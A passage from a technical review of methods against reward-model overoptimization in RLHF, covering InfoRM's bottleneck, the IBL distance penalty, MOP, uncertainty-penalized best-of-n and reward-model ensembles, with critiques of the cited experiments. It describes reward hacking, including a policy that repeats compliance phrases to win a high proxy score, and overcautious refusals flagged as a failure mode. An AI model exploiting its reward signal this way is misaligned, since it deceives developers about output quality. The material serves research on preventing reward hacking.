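where X is the pair of responses, S their compressed vectors and Y the preference label. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards keeping what predicts the label, and the second charges for whatever else S retains about the text. Neither term has a formula that one could evaluate on real text, so Miao and colleagues maximize a lower bound. For each comparison it is

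log σ( g(s_c) − g(s_r) ) − η · (K_c + K_r).

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. K_c and K_r are the KL divergences between the encoder's distributions for the chosen and rejected responses and a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with mean m and standard deviation d adds ½(m² + d² − 1 − log d²) to the divergence. If a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, it adds nothing and contains no information about the response. A coordinate with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8, or 0.38 after multiplying by the η of 0.1 that worked best. Encoding that detail improves the objective only if it raises the first part by more than 0.38 on average.

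The bottleneck removes information that doesn't predict labels, but a misleading feature can predict them well. If labelers usually chose the longer answer, length predicts the labels, and the objective doesn't distinguish it from a valid reason for preferring an answer. A later method, described in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalizes information about specific biases, such as length, sycophancy and format, so developers have to know which biases to look for.

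### The distance penalty

Before PPO begins, the starting model answers a set of prompts and InfoRM compresses each answer. Miao and colleagues compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix C of these vectors and store them. During training, each new response gets a Mahalanobis distance,

D = √( (s − μ)'C⁻¹(s − μ) ),

and PPO receives r − γD as its reward. They call the penalty IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularization, and γ sets its strength.

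The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a response lies from the mean, accounting for correlations between coordinates. A deviation of a given size increases the distance more along axes where the starting model's responses vary little, just as it increases elliptical uncertainty more along axes where the preference data are sparse.

With 128 coordinates, the starting model's responses have an average squared distance of 128 from the mean, so a typical one lies about 11.3 away. At the recommended γ of 0.1, the penalty lowers its reward by 1.13 points. If the vectors are roughly normal, these responses' distances vary by about 0.7, which changes their rewards by 0.07 points and barely affects their ranking. A response at a distance of 25 loses about 1.4 points more than a typical one.

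The formula closely resembles the one for elliptical uncertainty.

| | Elliptical uncertainty | IBL |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | √(e'M⁻¹e) | √((s − μ)'C⁻¹(s − μ)) |
| Vector | Final-layer embedding | Compressed vector |
| Data behind the matrix | Preference data | Starting model's responses |
| Centre | Zero | Average starting-model response |
| Matrix | Sum of outer products, plus λI | Covariance, which is an average |

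Both penalties take the square root, and neither matrix contains preference labels. Zhang and colleagues' AdvPO also subtracts an average response, which can come from the starting model, but it weights the deviation by a matrix built from preference data.

Elliptical uncertainty depends on how much evidence the reward model had. Because M is a sum, ten times as many similar comparisons reduce the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2. The Mahalanobis distance D depends only on how unusual the response is, so it stays the same however many responses the starting model writes. If both matrices were built from the same N vectors, with a mean of zero and a negligible λ, elliptical uncertainty would equal D/√N.

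IBL also takes little compute. Multiplying by C⁻¹ requires about 16,000 multiplications per response, roughly a thousandth of what elliptical uncertainty needs. Miao and colleagues note that this is less work than computing a KL penalty over a vocabulary of 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. PPO without a KL penalty also doesn't need to run a frozen copy of the starting model on every response, which is probably a larger saving, but they don't mention it.

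### Is it equivalent to pessimism?

Miao and colleagues argue that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimistic optimization. They assume that the reward is linear in s, and they begin with a confidence region built from chosen-minus-rejected differences, as in the theory of Zhu and colleagues. To connect it to the starting model, they expand each term of its matrix:

(s_c − s_r)(s_c − s_r)' = s_c s_c' + s_r s_r' − s_c s_r' − s_r s_c'.

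If both responses are independent draws from the starting model and the average s is zero, the last two terms average to zero. The sum over all pairs is then about twice the corresponding sum of ss' over the starting model's responses, so one matrix can replace the other. Minimizing the reward over the region gives a deduction proportional to √(s'C⁻¹s). The final version uses s − μ in place of s.

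The zero-mean assumption is harmless, because a centred covariance gives the same factor of two without it. The other assumptions are harder to accept. In the experiments, the starting models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared online, while the preference data came from Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains responses from other models. The assumption that the pairs are samples from the starting model therefore fails here. It suits pipelines like the one Ono and colleagues used, where the starting model generates both responses in every pair.

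Even there, the two responses aren't independent, because they answer the same prompt. Suppose one coordinate of s has a variance of 1 across the starting model's responses, 0.9 from differences between prompts and 0.1 from differences between answers to the same prompt. The prompt's contribution cancels within each pair, so the squared difference averages 0.2 instead of the 2 assumed in the argument. The comparisons then contain a tenth of the assumed information about that coordinate, so IBL understates its uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2.

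The bottleneck may reduce this error. A feature that depends only on the prompt can't help predict which response is preferred, so encoding it increases the bottleneck penalty without improving the prediction. But the prompt determines whether a refusal is appropriate, so a reward model trained partly on harmlessness probably retains some information about the prompt.

InfoRM's decoder is also a multilayer network, so the reward isn't linear in s. Finally, the derivation treats the worst case for the average reward as equal to the average of each response's worst case. The average of the worst cases is generally lower, as the comparison between AdvPO and per-response penalties showed, so IBL is more pessimistic than the objective it starts from. This isn't necessarily a defect, since SignCert-PO has the same property.

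By this argument, IBL reasonably approximates a per-response penalty when the starting model wrote the preference pairs and the compressed layer contains little information about the prompt. The argument doesn't prove that the two are equivalent for the models that Miao and colleagues trained.

### Detecting overoptimized responses

The evidence for IBL is that overoptimized responses tend to lie far from the starting model's responses in the compressed layer. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag severe repetition, overcautious refusals and off-topic answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses from the same trained policies. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups clearly.

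This evidence consists of plots of the distributions, with no detection or false-alarm rates. GPT-4's three criteria also describe obvious failures, which one would expect to look unlike normal answers. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error would meet none of them, so the test can't show whether distance detects that kind of overoptimization.

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) uses the distance to measure how far training has gone wrong. If the starting model's k-dimensional vectors are normally distributed, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if a squared distance at least that large has a probability below 1% under this distribution, and MOP is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. For k = 128, the threshold for D² is about 168, or a distance of 13.0, which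 is only 15% farther out than a typical response from the starting model.

The 1% level is not exact in practice. Miao and colleagues discard starting-model responses that lie too far from the mean to make the normal assumption more accurate, which shrinks C and increases the distances of the rest. They also apply a mapping to the compressed vectors that makes overoptimized responses stand out more. MOP is therefore better for comparing checkpoints than for estimating how many responses are bad.

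MOP is attractive mainly because it needs no gold model or human labels. In tests on Llama2-7B, MOP rose sharply late in training when either the bottleneck weight η or the penalty strength γ was below 0.1, and stayed low at 0.1 and above. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 for both, to avoid more compression or restraint than necessary, and GPT-4 win rates also peaked there. But IBL directly penalizes the distance that MOP measures, so only the win rates, not a low MOP, are independent evidence that the responses are good under IBL.

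Developers can also use MOP to decide when to stop training. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, PPO with an ordinary reward model did better when stopped according to MOP than when trained with a KL penalty. Stopping this way requires training InfoRM as a monitor, even though the policy optimizes a different reward model. The 2024 version of the method used a cruder index, computed by clustering the policy's responses and measuring the Euclidean distance from each cluster to the nearest starting-model response. Its rule was to stop when the index changed by more than ten times its average earlier change.

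### Win rates and gold rewards

The main experiments used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and colleagues trained each policy on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 then compared responses on four test sets, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows the first-named method's win percentage minus its loss percentage, as a range across the four models.

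| Test set | InfoRM vs standard reward model | InfoRM vs standard reward model with KL penalty | InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM | InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 20 to 67 | 47 to 61 | 3 to 12 | 34 to 46 |
| AlpacaFarm | 31 to 59 | 25 to 48 | 1 to 13 | 22 to 39 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 56 to 64 | −8 to 7 | 15 to 26 | 4 to 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 58 to 68 | −4 to 15 | 18 to 25 | 4 to 12 |

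On Llama2-7B, for example, adding IBL to InfoRM won 39.2% and lost 16.3% of comparisons on Anthropic-Harmless, but won 28.6% and lost 27.6% on AlpacaFarm.

The first column of results compares two reward models without any penalty, so the difference between them is the effect of the bottleneck. This effect is large on every test set. InfoRM also predicted preferences more accurately on unfamiliar data. With Llama2-7B, its accuracy was 68.7% on the RewardBench benchmark, against 64.9% for the standard reward model, though the two were almost equal on Anthropic's test data.

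Adding the IBL distance penalty to InfoRM made a much smaller difference on helpfulness prompts than on the two safety test sets, where performance with InfoRM alone still declined late in training. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, InfoRM without a penalty lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty on both safety sets. With IBL added, InfoRM beat that baseline on Anthropic-Harmless by 7 to 27 points across the four models. When Miao and colleagues trained with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which makes overoptimization less likely, InfoRM with IBL led InfoRM alone by only 9 points on Anthropic-Harmless and 2 on Anthropic-Helpful.

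They did not apply the distance penalty to a standard reward model, so their experiments can't show whether the penalty needs the bottleneck. They argue that it does, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to overoptimized responses. If so, elliptical uncertainty should have the same weakness, since it uses that representation. But their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which distorts distances and discards the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance depends on. And Zhang and colleagues found that elliptical uncertainty rose with reward error in standard reward models.

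IBL's results against KL penalties look strongest on Anthropic-Helpful, where it led by 34 to 46 points but beat InfoRM with no penalty by at most 12. The KL penalty must therefore have made the policy considerably worse than no penalty, and a weaker one would have closed much of the gap on those prompts. Miao and colleagues chose the coefficient by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, and a single policy had to handle both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. A coefficient strong enough to prevent overoptimization on harmlessness prompts may have been too strong for helpfulness prompts. IBL's real advantage may be that one setting worked for both. Win rates on each test set for all eight KL coefficients would show this more directly.

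IBL also replaced the KL penalty entirely, but it is unclear how far that result generalizes. Ono and colleagues found that their own method, which uses reward-model features, did not prevent the gold reward from collapsing on Pythia 1B when the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

The win rates come from single training runs, and GPT-4 judged all the comparisons. Response length probably doesn't explain IBL's advantage. Automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, but on Llama2-7B, InfoRM produced much shorter answers than the standard reward model, and IBL shortened them further.

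There are no gold-reward curves for IBL. The 2025 experiments trained on human preferences and tracked GPT-4 win rates instead. Win rates fell late in training under a standard reward model but stayed high with InfoRM and IBL. Ono and colleagues ran gold-reward tests of AdvPO and several other methods, but not IBL.

The 2024 paper used a gold reward model to test InfoRM without the distance penalty. Miao and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model as the gold model. With the largest standard proxy, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, especially after they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising. They also tried several KL coefficients with the standard proxy and the noisy labels. A stronger penalty helped up to a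 coefficient of 0.001 and then reduced the final gold reward, and no setting matched InfoRM. These results support InfoRM's bottleneck, but the evidence for the distance penalty still comes from GPT-4's judgements.

### Good responses unlike the starting model's

RLHF is meant to improve on the starting model's answers, but the Mahalanobis distance does not distinguish improvements from failures. Suppose the starting model almost never includes worked examples, and one direction in the compressed layer represents them. A policy that learns to include them might move ten standard deviations along that direction. If the response is otherwise typical, its distance rises from 11.3 to about 15.1, so it loses an extra 0.38 points and also counts as an outlier for MOP. A response that moved equally far by repeating itself would get the same penalty.

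Elliptical uncertainty can distinguish these cases if the preference data contain many comparisons between answers with and without worked examples. The data then provide good evidence about the value of worked examples, and a matrix of embedding differences gives low uncertainty to the direction that represents them. This matters most when the preference data contain much better answers than the starting model writes, for example from people or a stronger model. If the starting model wrote both responses in every pair, the data cover little beyond what it already does, and the two penalties should discourage roughly the same responses.

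Miao and colleagues argue, plausibly, that IBL leaves the policy more freedom than a KL penalty. A KL penalty discourages any rewording that is improbable under the starting model, even if the meaning stays the same. IBL penalizes only changes in the 128 compressed features, so the policy can rephrase an answer freely. This freedom also lets the policy exploit any error that those features don't capture.

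The helpfulness results show no sign that the penalty suppressed good responses, since IBL did at least as well as InfoRM alone with all four models. But these policies started from fine-tuned chat models and trained for a single pass over the prompts, so they may not have had time to improve in ways that moved their responses far from the starting model's. A longer run or a weaker starting model would better test whether the penalty limits improvement.

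One possible remedy is to move the reference point during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this for KL penalties by periodically resetting the reference model. With the strongest reward model, where overoptimization was less common, resets did slightly better than the paper's own method, which uses no KL penalty. An equivalent reset for IBL would recompute μ and C from a later policy's responses. But if that policy had already begun to exploit the reward model, its exploits would become part of the new reference data and the penalty would stop discouraging them.

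## Using the uncertainty in best-of-n selection

Best-of-n can use an uncertainty penalty without training a policy. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the developer computes a reward r and an uncertainty u for each, and the system returns the response with the highest value of

r − b·u.

If u is the elliptical uncertainty √(e'M⁻¹e), the penalized reward is the lowest score that any reward head in the confidence region would give the response. In the experiment that comes closest to using this formula, the gains over selecting by reward alone were small. The larger published gains come from methods that measure uncertainty in other ways.

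### Selecting by lower bound

The table shows four candidate responses and their penalized scores for three values of b, with the highest score in each column in bold.

| Candidate | Reward | Uncertainty | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.85 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Second | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | **1.4** |
| Third | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.05 | **2.7** | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 5.0 | 2.5 | **3.75** | 2.5 | −2.5 |

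The system returns the fourth candidate with no penalty or at b = 0.5, the third at b = 1, and the second at b = 3. Above b = 6 it would return the first, which has the lowest reward. When the coefficient is very large, the reward hardly affects the choice, and the system returns the most familiar response.

Selecting by lower bound limits how much quality the system can lose. Suppose every score is within b·u of the true reward r*. Let a* be the truly best candidate, a the selected one, and L the penalized score. The loss is

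r*(a*) − r*(a) = [r*(a*) − L(a*)] + [L(a*) − L(a)] + [L(a) − r*(a)].

The second bracket is never positive, because a has the highest L, and the third is never positive, because L is a lower bound. The first is at most 2b·u(a*), so the loss is at most twice the width b·u of the best response. For ordinary best-of-n, the corresponding bound is the width of the best response plus the width of the selected one. This bound can be very large when an unfamiliar response has a high score. The guarantee is weak if the best response is unfamiliar, and the penalty may then cause the system to reject it.

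Liu and colleagues, who applied this rule to language models, took the idea from pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past decisions. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) considers the simple case of choosing one action based on past rewards. An action with only one or two recorded rewards may have the highest average by luck, so the method subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. Elliptical uncertainty extends this idea. If each action has its own coordinate in the embedding, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others, an action with N records has elliptical uncertainty 1/√(λ + N). A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so counting exact repeats would be useless, but with embeddings, data on similar responses also lowers a response's uncertainty.

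A penalty that is equal for all candidates does not change which one is selected, because it lowers every score by the same amount. Because the candidates all answer the same prompt, a large shared component can hide the differences between their uncertainties.

A simple remedy in best-of-n is to subtract the candidates' average embedding from each embedding before computing the uncertainty. If the matrix is built from embedding differences, the result measures the reward model's uncertainty about a candidate's advantage over the average candidate, which is more relevant to selection. Ono and colleagues use the same kind of group average in policy training.

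Developers can also hedge against errors in the scores without measuring uncertainty, by choosing a candidate at random and giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. The benefit was modest, and no single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violating safety constraints. Random selection relies less on the top score even when the evidence for it is good. A lower bound on the reward can distinguish well-supported scores from poorly supported ones, but only if the uncertainty estimate is informative.

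### How selection differs from training

Best-of-n leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so every candidate is something the starting model would write. PPO updates the weights, so its outputs can move much further from the starting model's. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a heavily trained policy was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. It kept repeating phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The response received a proxy reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9.

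When the penalty is used in training, the policy can learn to write responses that combine a high score with low measured uncertainty, including responses that the embedding represents badly. In best-of-n selection, the penalty only reorders existing candidates, and the language model never learns from the winner. A larger n still makes it more likely that the winner has an overestimated reward or an underestimated uncertainty, but even 12,500 candidates correspond to a KL distance of at most 8.4.

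AdvPO's batch penalty has no obvious advantage in best-of-n selection, because each user receives a single response, and the worst reward head for that response gives exactly the per-response penalty.

Selection is also much cheaper to study. A developer can compute the rewards and uncertainties once and then try every value of b without retraining anything. The same pool of N responses also gives results for every smaller n. If the developer sorts the pool from the lowest penalized score to the highest, the response in position i is the best of a random subset of n with probability

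C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four responses and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the expected gold reward of best-of-2. Yang and colleagues used this method on 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

A developer can't use the proxy reward to choose b, because any penalty that changes the selection lowers the proxy reward of the selected response. High proxy rewards can also mislead when comparing reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard reward model produced the highest proxy scores of three models in best-of-n tests with up to 405 responses, but the responses it selected had the lowest gold scores. Developers therefore need human judgements, checkable answers or a gold model to choose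 b.

### An elliptical lower bound on real preference data

Liu and colleagues tested a lower bound that is close to elliptical uncertainty. Their reward is linear in a fixed embedding, with weight vector φ. Their model also estimates each labeler's reliability, s, from characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. The probability that a labeler prefers one response to another is σ(s·φ·z), where z is the difference between the two embeddings. A labeler with a large s usually chooses the response with the higher reward, one with s = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative s tends to choose the worse response.

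The lower bound for a response with embedding e is

φ̂·e − q·√(e'Se/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, not the number of sampled responses, and q sets the confidence level. The matrix S is the inverse of A − BC⁻¹B'. Here A is the average of p(1 − p)s²zz' over the comparisons, with p the predicted probability of a preference. The term BC⁻¹B' accounts for having to estimate the labelers' reliability from the same data, which makes the uncertainty larger. If every labeler had a known reliability of 1, S/n would be the covariance of the Laplace approximation for the reward head, without the regularizing λ.

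Liu and colleagues prove that this formula gives the worst score in the corresponding confidence region. They also prove a bound on the expected loss from selecting answers by this score. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. It depends on how well the comparisons cover the best answers, and poor coverage of bad answers does not weaken it.

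There are two reasons to treat the guarantee cautiously. First, it averages the best answers' embeddings over prompts before measuring their uncertainty. This lets deviations in opposite directions cancel, even though a bad choice on one prompt doesn't make up for a bad choice on another. Applying the three-bracket argument to each prompt separately gives the average of the individual uncertainties instead, which is never smaller than the uncertainty of the averaged embedding. Second, the region has to contain the whole reward head, so the experiment's 2,048-dimensional embeddings require a radius of about 46 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

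Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They turned its ratings into 42,306 pairs, used 80% of them for training, and took embeddings from the language model OPT-1.3B. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, supplied the gold rewards.

They added the lower bound to ordinary best-of-n and to three variants that already had another penalty. One of those variants penalizes a candidate's Wasserstein distance from the language model's output distribution, which is the candidate's average distance from the model's other responses. The table shows the gold rewards for ordinary best-of-n and this variant.

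| Responses sampled | Reward only | Lower bound | Reward and distance | Lower bound and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

The lower bound raised the gold reward of ordinary best-of-n by 0.7% to 2.2%. Across all four selection rules, it helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons share prompts and candidates, and the results have no error bars, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks.

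The lower bound also did almost nothing to stop overoptimization. Between 40 and 128 responses, the gold reward fell by about 50 points with or without it. The distance penalty made a much larger difference, adding 134 points at 20 responses, and a penalty on short answers added 42. In this experiment, the gold model's scores apparently depended much more on whether an answer was typical or short than on statistical uncertainty about the reward head.

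The effect may have been small because the uncertainties were large but similar across candidates, so they mostly canceled. In a separate comparison of two language models, one pair of answers had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.138 to 1.183. That interval assumes the errors in the two rewards are independent, although both rewards come from the same estimated head. Computing the uncertainty from the difference between the two embeddings would remove the error the rewards share. To test whether the uncertainties canceled, one could measure how much they vary among answers to the same prompt.

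### Uncertainty in more than the final layer

Yang and colleagues tried a broader kind of uncertainty in 2024. They trained a reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. They applied a Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights to get a normal distribution over them, centered on the trained values.

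For small changes in the weights, the score changes almost linearly. If g is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the LoRA weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those weights, the variance of the score is

Λ = g'Σg.

This formula has the same form as the square of the elliptical uncertainty, with a gradient in place of the embedding. If the reward head were the only uncertain part of the model, the gradient would be the embedding, and the formula would reduce to e'M⁻¹e from Bayesian linear regression, with a suitably weighted M.

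LoRA also adjusts layers before the head, so this method covers uncertainty about how the model forms the embedding. Two responses with the same final-layer embedding always have the same elliptical uncertainty, but their gradients in earlier layers can differ. The method can therefore flag some errors that elliptical uncertainty misses, but it needs an extra gradient computation for every response.

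Yang and colleagues tested a standard-deviation penalty, r − k√Λ, and a variance penalty, r − kΛ. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the responses, a 70-million-parameter proxy scored them, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on human preferences from AlpacaFarm. When selecting by the proxy reward alone, the gold reward eventually fell as n increased. Both penalties gave considerably higher gold rewards. They performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller n. Adding the penalty to an ensemble of reward models also helped.

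This is better evidence for uncertainty penalties in best-of-n than Liu and colleagues' small gains, but it comes from one very weak proxy and a single gold model. Yang and colleagues also plot their results as curves without giving a table of numbers. They did not test a Laplace approximation restricted to the reward head, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the earlier layers. Such gaps are common because, as *RewardUQ* notes, most studies of reward uncertainty adopt one method without systematically comparing it with others.

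### Penalizing errors in predicting features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second neural network to measure how unfamiliar a response is. The network is trained on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features, taken from its tenth layer. If it predicts the features of a new response badly, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long added such prediction errors to the reward to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the squared error as a penalty.

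They trained the predictor on up to 5,000 responses that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They tested on GSM8K, the harder math problems of MATH-500, and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The same language model wrote up to 512 responses to each test problem, and an older DeBERTa reward model scored them. Because the test problems had checkable answers, they measured accuracy instead of a gold reward.

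| Test | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward and uncertainty, n = 512 | Uncertainty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At 512 responses, adding the uncertainty penalty improved accuracy on all three tests. But sampling fewer responses, the best-of-n equivalent of stopping training early, could also avoid much of the accuracy loss from selecting by reward alone. On GSM8K, peak accuracy was still higher with the combined score (82.6%) than with reward alone (79.3%). On the other two tests, the combined score at 512 responses was less accurate than reward alone at its best n.

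Uncertainty alone did better than the combined score on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. The reward model's scores must have been making selection worse there, and the penalty helped largely by reducing their influence. On GSM8K, uncertainty alone was within a point of the combined score. A separate test of the penalty's weight also suggests that reducing the reward's influence helped. On a scale from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (uncertainty alone), a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at 512 responses only from 71.2% to 72.5%, while 0.8 raised it to 81.0%.

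The penalty also worked partly as a format filter. Yu and colleagues observe that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some ignore the answer format the prompt asked for, and that the penalty removes those responses. In their examples, the reward model gives higher scores to long explanations that omit the required format. A useful baseline would discard badly formatted responses first and then select by reward. Without it, we can't tell from the results how much the penalty detects unreliable rewards and how much it detects missing formatting.

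Formatting might also help explain why these results differ from those of Gui and colleagues. They found no statistically supported decline with 256 answers per mathematics problem when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found declines with three reward models, including two small ones from 2025.

### What the linear theory shares with elliptical uncertainty

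Yu and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which responses are embeddings drawn from a normal distribution. The training data cover only a subspace V of the embedding space. The true reward depends only on the part of an embedding inside V, and the learned reward is correct there. Outside V, the learned head has weights φ̂⊥ that should be zero. If e⊥ is the part of a response's embedding outside V, the scoring error is

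|φ̂⊥·e⊥| ≤ ‖φ̂⊥‖ · ‖e⊥‖,

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The remaining step is to show that the prediction error measures ‖e⊥‖. A linear predictor trained on data inside V learns to match its target there, but training never changes its random initial weights outside V. Its error on a new response is therefore roughly proportional to ‖e⊥‖, so subtracting a large enough multiple of that error gives a lower bound on the true reward.

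Elliptical uncertainty measures the same thing in this case. If the preference data lie in V and cover all of it well, each eigenvalue of M inside V is large and each one outside equals λ. The part of the uncertainty inside V then nearly vanishes, leaving

√(e'M⁻¹e) ≈ ‖e⊥‖/√λ.

With less data, the two measures differ. Elliptical uncertainty in a direction falls gradually as examples accumulate there, while a linear predictor trained to convergence has no error anywhere in V, even in directions with only a few examples.

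The theory does not explain the declines in the experiments. Suppose that the true reward and the scoring error each have a standard deviation of 1 across responses. Then, for any n, selecting by estimated reward alone obtains 1/√2, or 71%, of the best available improvement over an average response, so the selected response keeps getting better as n grows.

The pessimistic rule's loss, by contrast, stays below a fixed limit, so it becomes negligible compared with the best available improvement as n grows. How large n must be depends on the number of uncovered dimensions. With one uncovered dimension, the smallest coefficient the theory allows removes every overestimate exactly. With 100 of equal variance, every response lies about 10 units outside V, give or take 0.7, so the penalty deducts nearly the same amount from each and helps little at ordinary values of n. Elliptical uncertainty has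 the same problem if the preference data leave many directions uncovered.

The practical method is also further from elliptical uncertainty than the theory implies. It penalizes the squared prediction error, while the theorem uses the error itself. It takes features from the tenth layer instead of the final one. It also trains on the language model's own responses instead of preference data, and in that respect is closer to Miao and colleagues' distance penalty.

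Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower accuracy at 512 responses, 78.4% to 80.2% against 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to strong predictors also doing well on unfamiliar responses. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network worked much worse, with at most 74.9% at 512 responses, so the reward model's features contain useful information about which responses to avoid.

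It is unclear whether an inverse covariance matrix could extract that information equally well, because Yu and colleagues compared their method with other sampling rules but not with an elliptical penalty. The comparison would require only embeddings of the existing responses and a matrix built from either preference data or the predictor's training responses. Testing both matrices would also show whether familiarity to the reward model or to the language model matters more.

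## Comparison with reward-model ensembles in accuracy and cost

The main alternative to elliptical uncertainty is to measure how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a response. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained with elliptical uncertainty did better than policies trained with ensembles, but those ensembles appear to have been weak. Full ensembles take several times as much compute to train and run. An ensemble whose members share one network is a fairer comparison because it takes about as much compute as elliptical uncertainty.

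### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_K of K reward models into one reward. With r̄ for the average score, they are

mean: r̄

minimum: min(r₁, …, r_K)

mean minus variance: r̄ − γ · (1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried subtracting the standard deviation. The table applies these rules to two responses, each scored by five models.

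| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| B | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 7.0 | 2.20 | 0.8 | −0.69 | −0.20 |

One faulty model is enough to put B ahead on the mean, but A ranks higher under all the other rules. If all five models had given B a 7, B would have ranked higher under every rule.

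Raw disagreement between reward models can also be misleading. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so each model can add a different constant to all the scores for a prompt. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models identically and scored the response pairs in RewardBench. On reasoning prompts, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the better response's score, but only 0.09 for the score gap between the two responses. If the errors in the two scores were independent and equally large, the variance of the gap would be about 9.4, so about 99% of the disagreement cancels. On ordinary chat prompts, the variance was 4.22 for the better response's score and 2.37 for the gap.

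When such offsets dominate, the minimum mostly follows whichever model has the lowest offset for that prompt, so the ensemble acts much like a single model on that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small multiple of (r_c + r_r)² to the training loss, which pulls the sum of the chosen and rejected scores towards zero. One could also subtract each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt before measuring disagreement. Elliptical uncertainty needs a similar correction for what the embeddings of responses to the same prompt have in common.

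### Gold-reward results for full ensembles

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in the random initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, 25% of the labels were wrong.

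In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point, so they are hard to compare with other studies. Combining the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or penalizing variance showed no overoptimization, but taking the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

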